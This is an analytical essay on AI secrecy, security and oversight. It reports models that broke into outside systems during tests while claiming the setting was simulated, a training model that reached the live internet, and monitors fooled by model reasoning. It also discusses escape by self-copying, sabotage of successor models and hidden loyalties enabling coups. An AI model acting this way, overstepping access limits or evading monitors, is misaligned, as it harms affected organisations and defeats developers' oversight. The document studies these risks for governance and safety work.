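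In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on what the models said. Its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model became more likely to admit that it might do harm, but its behavior changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue the task.

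The incidents give some support to both sides of the argument about superintelligence. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, worked with other models or tried to hide what they had done. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. That looks like the gradual learning that Yudkowsky and Soares's critics expect. But Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious, and it could not find a single cause. The newer models also said every time, correctly, that they thought they were in a simulation, so their behaviour on a real network is less certain.

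### OpenAI's pauses

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its research systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August.

A second pause followed within weeks. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to use a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all training, testing and use of software tools by its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's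 *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

OpenAI used the 11-day pause to fix and test the controls that had failed. Stopping for several months would be harder without a secure lead.

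### Which security measures also work against a model

| Measure | Effect on a thief | Effect on a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | Blocks theft over the internet | Keeps the model from reaching outside systems |
| Guarded weights | Make the model hard to copy | Make it hard for the model to copy itself elsewhere |
| Giving each user or program only the access it needs | Limits what one stolen password reveals | Limits what the model can damage |
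| Security clearances | Exclude some spies | None |
| Non-disclosure | Keeps methods from rivals | Almost none |

Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The slow outgoing connections of an SL5 weight enclave would also make it hard for a model to escape by copying itself.

A limit on outgoing data is much less useful against a model that attacks other computers from the servers it already runs on. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. At 10 kilobytes a second, a model could send 1.2 gigabytes in 34 hours, which is easily enough to attack another computer. Preventing such attacks requires cutting the connection completely, which a company cannot do for a model that serves customers over the internet.

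Even a perfectly isolated model could do harm inside the company. If it writes the company's software and prepares training data, it could add hidden flaws or corrupt later models. The company therefore has to monitor what the model does as well as what it can access. OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Staff who receive a top-priority alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

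Monitors can also be wrong. Anthropic found that a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after it has acted would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Research cited by Fortune (2026) shows that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its actual motives. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour in the Mythos 5 incident.

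Clearances and non-disclosure agreements would not have prevented any of these incidents, since a loyal and discreet team could have run every test. Non-disclosure has one small use, which is to keep a model from learning how its monitors work and perhaps finding ways around them. A company can keep those details confidential without hiding incidents.

### Models that only their developers use

Many of the risks begin during internal deployment, when a company uses a model in its own work before or without releasing it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff a model designed to work on a task for a long time. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring of whole tasks before it let staff use the model again.

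Apollo Research studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues against checking only the finished model, because a misaligned model might start running unauthorised copies of itself inside a company or tamper with its successor long before release. A test of the final version would come too late and could not show how well the company's monitors had worked.

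The law requires companies to report a little about internal use. California's SB 53 makes developers assess catastrophic risks from it and send officials summaries every quarter. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks how a company uses a model in developing and testing others. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, found that neither specifies what information the company should disclose or make public. They propose questions about four subjects:

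- **Capabilities:** How does the internal model differ from the public ones, and how well does it do on tests of AI research?
- **Usage:** What tasks does it perform, how long does it work without human direction, and what share of its changes to the training process does an expert review?
- **Safeguards:** What monitoring is in place, and has the company tested whether the model can fool it?
- **Governance:** Who has access, which uses are forbidden, and what happens after an incident?

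Some of the answers could help competitors. For example, a sudden shift of computing power to internal work might reveal that a company had found a valuable way to automate its research, and rivals might speed up in response. A detailed account of the monitors could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade them. Charnock and colleagues therefore want companies to publish summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They suggest reporting test scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

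A company decides how much its summary reveals. It could truthfully report that people review the model's work without mentioning that they approve nearly all of it unread. But even partial disclosure can help others. Anthropic notified the organisations whose systems its models had broken into, so they could repair the damage. The Soviet military, by contrast, left doctors in Sverdlovsk to guess at the cause of an outbreak. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports also gave other developers a reason to look for similar failures in their own tests.

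### Secret capabilities and concentrated power

A model that does exactly what its developers want could still be dangerous if the wrong people controlled it. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could help a small group seize power, even in an established democracy.

In the past, anyone attempting a coup needed the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and engineers, who could refuse orders or warn others. If AI systems can do much of their work, a leader needs fewer of them. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI that is loyal to one person instead of to the law, and about loyalties hidden in a model during training. They also worry about a few people having sole access to AI abilities such as planning, hacking and designing weapons.

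Secrecy makes all three easier. If only a few executives know how capable a model is, nobody else can object to what they ask it to do. Compartmentalisation could hide a project's purpose even from its own staff, as it did in the Soviet weapons programme. A hidden loyalty would also be harder to find if only the people who might have put it there could inspect the model.

The argument depends on AI systems becoming able to replace large numbers of people, including some who now control weapons and government offices. No company has shown that it has such systems. Competition may also prevent any one company from getting far enough ahead. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. However, a rival can't offset a secret capability unless it has something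 similar, and a government can't respond to one it doesn't know about.

Weak security would not be a good remedy, because a thief might also use a stolen model to seize power. Davidson and colleagues want developers to share access to capabilities and information about them with several independent groups. That would expose the model to a few more people but make it harder for any one person to use it unnoticed. Outside inspectors would need permission to see what the company was doing, and employees would need to be able to talk to them.

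### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI showed how rules that protect secrets can conflict with such conversations. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company announced on 9 October that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

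The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI insists that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

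Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher could break a reasonable rule while trying to give an evaluator information they needed. Outsiders cannot tell how serious the breach was, because the messages that would show this are confidential. But other employees could have become more cautious without knowing the details. If they now hesitate to speak to evaluators even when the rules allow it, the company may miss warnings about its own models.

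### Confidential access for outsiders

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise between secrecy and publication. Independent auditors would see confidential information about a company's models, security and decisions, then publish conclusions that others could rely on. Companies already let financial auditors see their accounts without publishing every transaction.

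The proposal has four levels of assurance. Auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them at the lowest level, and could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important at the highest. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers, because the top two are not yet feasible. They also warn that auditors could lose their independence if the companies they assess choose and pay them.

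Anthropic has gone furthest towards this kind of access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to the METR staff's reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

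METR was also investigating Anthropic's four incidents under a separate agreement that allowed employees to share confidential information with it. Anthropic's first search had covered roughly 141,000 test records but missed some in which a model had internet access. Before METR's investigation began, staff gathering material for it found the missing records, which revealed the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

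Sam Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups that would work inside the company, but their access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested.

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team is looking for signs that models work against their developers and checking whether anyone would notice. METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, is spending six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company, studies what happens inside models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

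The assessors can publish reports within limits. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unflattering. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further condition that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is sensible if publication would help an attacker.

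Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a more serious restriction. Transluce's staff can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish any results about such models, so the public will learn least about the models whose use is hardest to see from outside. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than the company's managers will read them. It is not accepting payment from OpenAI and can publicly report which access requests the company refused.

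Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. After the dismissals, an employee with a complaint might well decide not to contact them. OpenAI replied that the assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

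On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI's limits on access during the pilot might leave Apollo unable to reach a firm conclusion. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that such programmes might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or companies ignored their findings.

Protecting secrets is a weak reason to keep the access so narrow. In the earlier example of a technique known to 500 staff, adding 20 assessors as trustworthy as the staff would shorten the company's expected lead of 3.4 months by about 14 hours. Even if each assessor were ten times as likely to leak as a staff member, the lead would shrink by less than six days. Assessors who can see across compartments could do more damage than most employees, as Fuchs did at Los Alamos, so the company has good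 reason to vet them and make them work on its own machines. It could do both and still let them read internal messages and speak to any employee.

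## How the cases compare

A company that lets in vetted assessors loses very little of its lead. It is harder to say whether the lead was worth protecting, and the answer varies across the nine cases. In the table, the lead is the time before outsiders had the same knowledge or ability, except for the Soviet germ weapons programme, where it is the time the secret held.

| Case | What was secret | Who held it | How it got out | Lead | Scarce material needed? | Fix possible? | Does the danger depend on intent? |
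|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Bomb design and production methods | Over 100,000 workers, few of whom knew the purpose | Spies, then Hiroshima and the Smyth Report | 4 years | Yes, plutonium or enriched uranium | No | Yes, apart from the feared ignition of the atmosphere |
| Nuclear designs after 1945 | Weapon and centrifuge designs | Weapons laboratories and contractors | Theft, and rediscovery from public sources | Under 3 years for a basic design on paper | Yes, the same | No | Mostly |
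| Soviet germ weapons | The programme itself | 25,000 to 32,000 staff, many unaware of its purpose | A defector, ten years after a suspicious accident | 16 years | No, but rare skills | Partly, with antibiotics and vaccines | Not for accidents |
| Bird flu papers | Details of two experiments | Two teams, reviewers and an advisory board | Authorised publication | A few months | Partly, virus samples and a specialist laboratory | Partly, with vaccines and monitoring | Not for accidents |
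| Cryptography | New methods and weaknesses | Small groups at GCHQ, the NSA and IBM, later two AI companies | Rediscovery (the 2026 weaknesses remain secret) | 2 to at least 16 years | No, though some attacks need great computing power | Yes, by replacing the cipher | Yes |
| AI model weights | The file of numbers | Developers and some customers | Outsiders with authorised copies leaked two models | About a week for LLaMA | Yes, chips | Hardly, once copies spread | Mostly |
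| AI know-how | How OpenAI trained o1 | Unknown, perhaps hundreds | Rediscovery after the product's release | 4 months from release | Yes, chips | No | Mostly |
| Restricted AI models | Access to Mythos Preview | Anthropic and about 200 organisations | A rival built a similar model | Under 3 months on one test | Yes, chips | Yes, by repairing software | Yes |
| Misaligned AI | Nothing that affected the harm | The developers | The models reached outside systems themselves | None | Yes, chips | Partly, with isolation and monitoring | No |

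Secrets that never came out are missing from the table, so secrecy may work better than it suggests.

### Which secrets made people safer

How long a secret lasted is a poor guide to whether it did any good. The Soviet programme and differential cryptanalysis both stayed secret for about 16 years. IBM used its knowledge of differential cryptanalysis to protect people who relied on its cipher, while the Soviet military left doctors to guess the cause of an epidemic. GCHQ had public-key encryption years before anyone else and seems to have done little with it.

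Secrecy did the most good when the people keeping the secret used the time to fix the vulnerability. IBM strengthened DES before anyone used it, and the scientists who found a gap in DNA screening helped to close most of it before they published. Nobody could fix the world's vulnerability to nuclear weapons, so secrecy about the bomb could only delay its spread. That was enough during the war because the Allies had to stay ahead only until Germany was defeated, but competition in AI has no such end date.

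Secrets were also more useful when they protected access to something scarce. A stolen bomb design was of little use without plutonium, while stolen centrifuge designs helped Pakistan make bomb material. In cryptography, attackers usually needed no scarce material, so the secret had to provide all the protection.

It also mattered who was denied the information. The screening researchers told the people who could fix the problem, but the Soviet military told nobody, and the designers of the Japanese cipher FEAL never heard about the attack that would break it. Where the danger was an accident, keeping information from outsiders did not protect the public from the people already doing the work.

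### Where AI is different

AI resembles nuclear weapons most in its need for a scarce input. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. But chips are a weaker barrier than plutonium, because better techniques keep reducing the number needed. Another difference is that most countries that could have built a bomb decided they didn't want one, while the leading AI companies all want more capable models.

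The Soviet germ weapons programme is a closer comparison for what happens inside an AI company. In both, the organisation learns about an accident first and has reasons to keep quiet. However, AI companies published accounts of the break-ins by their models within weeks or months. Their employees can also resign and talk to other people in the field, which Soviet weapons scientists had much less freedom to do.

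AI research grew out of the same open academic culture that produced the bird flu papers. In both fields, people have tried to withhold details after announcing that something worked. But unlike the flu laboratories, AI companies are selling a product. They have to show customers what their models can do, and rivals can train on the models' outputs.

Cryptography is the closest match for dangerous discoveries, because an important result can fit on a page. Outsiders once took years to repeat such work, but in 2026 two companies found weaknesses separately within months. They had similar tools and were looking in the same places.

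AI companies may lose more secrets through staff who change jobs than through spies. Suppose 500 people know a technique, a tenth of them move to competitors each year, and one in 25 of those who move uses it in the new job. That makes two leaks a year, so the secret would last six months on average even if nobody stole a file or rediscovered the technique. Los Alamos did not have this problem, because its physicists could not leave for better-paid jobs at a rival bomb laboratory.

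Having several leading AI companies also changes how they use their resources. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts those resources towards speed. The United States had only one wartime atomic bomb project, so General Groves never had to worry that a domestic competitor would finish first.

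### How the main positions read this record

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that American laboratories were practically giving their most important secrets to China. He thought know-how needed protection even sooner than model weights, because companies were already developing the techniques behind future systems. He estimated that these techniques could be as valuable as having ten to a hundred times more computing power. He wanted isolated data centres, strict vetting and government help. He accepted that these measures would slow research, because he thought it better to work at 90 per cent of full speed and keep the results than to have everything stolen.

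Aschenbrenner's purpose was partly safety. He argued that the United States could spend an extra six months making a superintelligent system safe if it had a lead of one or two years, but would have to race if its lead were only one or two months.

Fermi's unpublished measurement of carbon is the best support for Aschenbrenner, who cites it himself. Withholding that one number may have helped keep German physicists on the wrong path. DeepSeek's R1 is the hardest case for Aschenbrenner's argument, because the company seems to have caught up with o1 mainly by using published research. He could reply that leading companies now publish much less, so a future rival would have less to work from. That is reasonable, but publishing less doesn't protect ideas that rivals can infer from a product.

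Ladish and Heim worry less about one country than about any careless developer who might take the lead through theft. They expect developers to compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Better security would make it harder for incautious groups to catch up, and would also reduce the pressure on careful ones to hurry. They think this security will take an extraordinary effort because an AI system depends on so much software, hardware and outside help. The Linux kernel alone, the core of an operating system that many servers use, has more than 20 million lines of code.

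They also warn that attackers will go after suppliers, so their best case is A. Q. Khan, who got centrifuge secrets through a contractor. The Manhattan Project is their hardest case. They cite it as a security failure despite the enormous stakes, but that failure also raises doubts about whether an extraordinary effort would be enough. They answer that making theft harder is worthwhile even if some attackers succeed.

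Besides guarding against theft, they want developers to look for ways their systems could fail. In their example, someone puts a risky model in a software container and assumes it is isolated. The break-ins of 2026 confirmed this warning, although no thief was involved.

Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist and engineer, thought that secrecy eventually weakens the people who rely on it. *The Weapon of Openness* (Kantrowitz 1989) distinguishes ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished errors", which powerful people have reasons to defend. Critics can attack a cherished error in meetings and journals when science is open, but in a secret project the dispute becomes a political fight that the better-connected side tends to win. Kantrowitz also thought that secrecy spreads corruption, because people learn to use it to hide waste and get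 ahead.

He accepted some secrecy, such as about the positions of submarines, and thought it could work for a short time in a new wartime organisation whose members still had the habits of open science. In peacetime, he wanted cheap, unclassified research to run alongside secret programmes but separately from them. For missile defence, scientists would openly study whether a defence could tell warheads from decoys, while the military kept its own decoy designs secret.

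Kantrowitz can account for the Manhattan Project with his exception for wartime. The Soviet germ weapons programme supports his view best, because it had decades of secrecy and political interference and produced disappointing results for its size. Differential cryptanalysis is the hardest case for his view to explain. When IBM found the attack, the NSA had worked in secret for more than twenty years and was still well ahead of the few academics in the field.

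Many private companies also develop products in secret without failing. Customers and competitors punish them if a product doesn't work, which may partly fill the role Kantrowitz gave to outside critics. But customers can't easily punish a company for a hidden safety problem until it has hurt someone, so his argument applies better to an AI company's safety claims than to its engineering.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom examined how each kind of openness would affect competition and safety. He argued that if all developers had the same algorithms and code, they would be more evenly matched when one of them was about to build superintelligence, so the leader might be unable to pause. In his example, a team needs six months to build and test controls after the rest of the system works, and a less careful team overtakes it during that time. The leader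 might also lose its lead if it used a safety method that made its system much slower.

Bostrom favoured openness about safety techniques and developers' goals. He argued that outsiders might help more with safety than with performance, because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. He was less sure about openness on capabilities, which helps society to prepare but may intensify the race. He also thought openness about methods did less harm in the early years, because most early ideas would spread anyway before AI became dangerous. But a company that plans to become secretive later can't credibly promise to share the benefits.

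R1 is good evidence for Bostrom's view of competition, since DeepSeek helped other groups to follow by publishing its method and weights. The bird flu papers are a harder case for his view, because the mutations that health officials wanted to look for were the same ones that someone would need to copy the virus. The scientists could not share the useful part without the dangerous part. Some AI safety methods, such as training on people's judgements, have a similar problem because they also make a model more useful.

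Supporters of selective disclosure would give information to whoever can do the most good and the least harm with it. They would often publish it, for instance when attackers already know it or couldn't use it, and otherwise choose recipients carefully. The withheld data on DNA screening is the strongest example in their favor, because the few people who needed it were easy to identify. The leak of LLaMA counts most against them, since Meta also gave its model only to applicants it approved and lost control of it in about a week. Recipients are easier to trust when there are few of them or when, as with Mythos Preview, they can use the model but never receive a copy.

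In much of this disagreement, the two sides are discussing different kinds of information. A company could guard its weights as closely as Aschenbrenner wants and still publish the results of its safety tests, as Kantrowitz and Bostrom would want. The real conflict is over what a company should reveal about the capabilities of its unreleased models, because that disclosure affects whether anyone would use a lead for safety.

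### Would a lead be spent on safety?

The American atomic monopoly, which lasted four years, is a discouraging precedent. In December 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to propose a United Nations commission on atomic energy, but they didn't discuss the substance of controls until June 1946. The lead gave the United States an opportunity to negotiate, but the country was slow to use it.

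AI companies have recently delayed some work for safety. OpenAI paused twice after its own controls failed. Anthropic delayed training for six weeks without an incident prompting it, which is better evidence that a leading company will slow down by choice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has also given up revenue and "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. He thinks companies can make the risks very small with the right choices, but he rejects a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

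Amodei was in an awkward position to make this case. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive first called for a slowdown in September. Karpf accepts that competition is dangerous but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. A slowdown that applied to everyone might also help keep Anthropic in front.

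Outsiders also have difficulty telling what a company gives up by delaying. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted Amodei's announcement on the forum LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of training and moved its chips to the next stage of work. Another replied that using a false pause as cover would be so serious that somebody would probably expose it. Exposure would depend on employees being willing to speak, and the dismissals at OpenAI may have made them less willing.

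According to the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would therefore use up about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China, but could use up nearly half of one company's lead over its closest American rival.

Better security against Chinese spies might preserve the national lead, but the company in front would still have an American competitor three months behind. It could not use the whole national lead for safety work unless an agreement or a law made its American rivals slow down too.

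Anthropic has argued that the United States could widen its lead in AI and lock it in at 12 to 24 months, and blames distillation and evasion of chip export controls for the narrow gap today. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project that the leading country is four to eight months ahead. If the leader stopped, its rival would need about a year to catch up, so a pause could last somewhat longer than the lead.

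Even that might be far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international agreement. If the group is right, security could at most give those negotiations more time. But if Aschenbrenner's extra six months would be enough, a well-protected lead could be decisive. Nobody knows how long the safety work will take, and this uncertainty matters more to the argument than the exact size of the lead.

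One way to use a lead is to wait before putting a new model to work on improving the next one. Amodei proposes an initial legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks if the company maintained it throughout the period of rapid progress. Two months is a quarter to a half of the four-to-eight-month lead, so American companies could probably wait that long and stay ahead even if China did nothing similar. Companies seem willing to accept delays of weeks on their own, but there is no good evidence yet that they would accept delays of many months.

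An economic model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) helps to explain why. In it, two companies can speed up, slow down or stop developing their technology at any time, while safety improves at a steady rate. Whenever the leading company's technology advances beyond what is safe, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each company earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's improves.

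Suppose, using invented numbers, that both companies in the model increase their profits by 20 per cent a year if they race, and that safety advances half as fast as racing companies do. Keeping pace with safety would then cut their growth to 10 per cent. If the risk is constant whenever they are ahead of safety, slowing down together pays only if racing carries a disaster rate of more than 10 per cent a year, which amounts to a 39 per cent chance of disaster over five years. The companies accept so much risk because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also cared about the harm to society would slow down more readily.

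When risk rises to intermediate levels, the companies may still race, or they may slow down, depending on what each expects the other to do. In the outcome where they slow down, a company with a clear lead may first race some distance beyond what is safe, then pause until safety or its rival catches up. Meanwhile, the company behind keeps racing. The leader does use its lead for safety, but only after taking some of the risk.

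Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy about capabilities makes restraint harder. A company that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to break an understanding to go slowly. Secrecy can therefore preserve a lead while removing a reason to use it for safety. This problem comes from hiding how capable a model is, which a company can reveal without giving away the model's weights or training methods.

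The company that falls behind may also become more reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were losing, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A game is weak evidence about companies or governments, but it suggests that a leader should consider how its rivals will react as well as how to use its lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

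A government that wanted companies to use a lead for safety work would need to know what research they were doing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers a pause in which a company moves the computing power it used for improving its models to safety research. To enforce the pause, a regulator would have to check that the company had stopped improving its models and that its safety research was genuine. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend a "trust but verify" approach, with outside evaluation and legal protection for whistleblowers. Auditors bound by confidentiality could carry out these checks.
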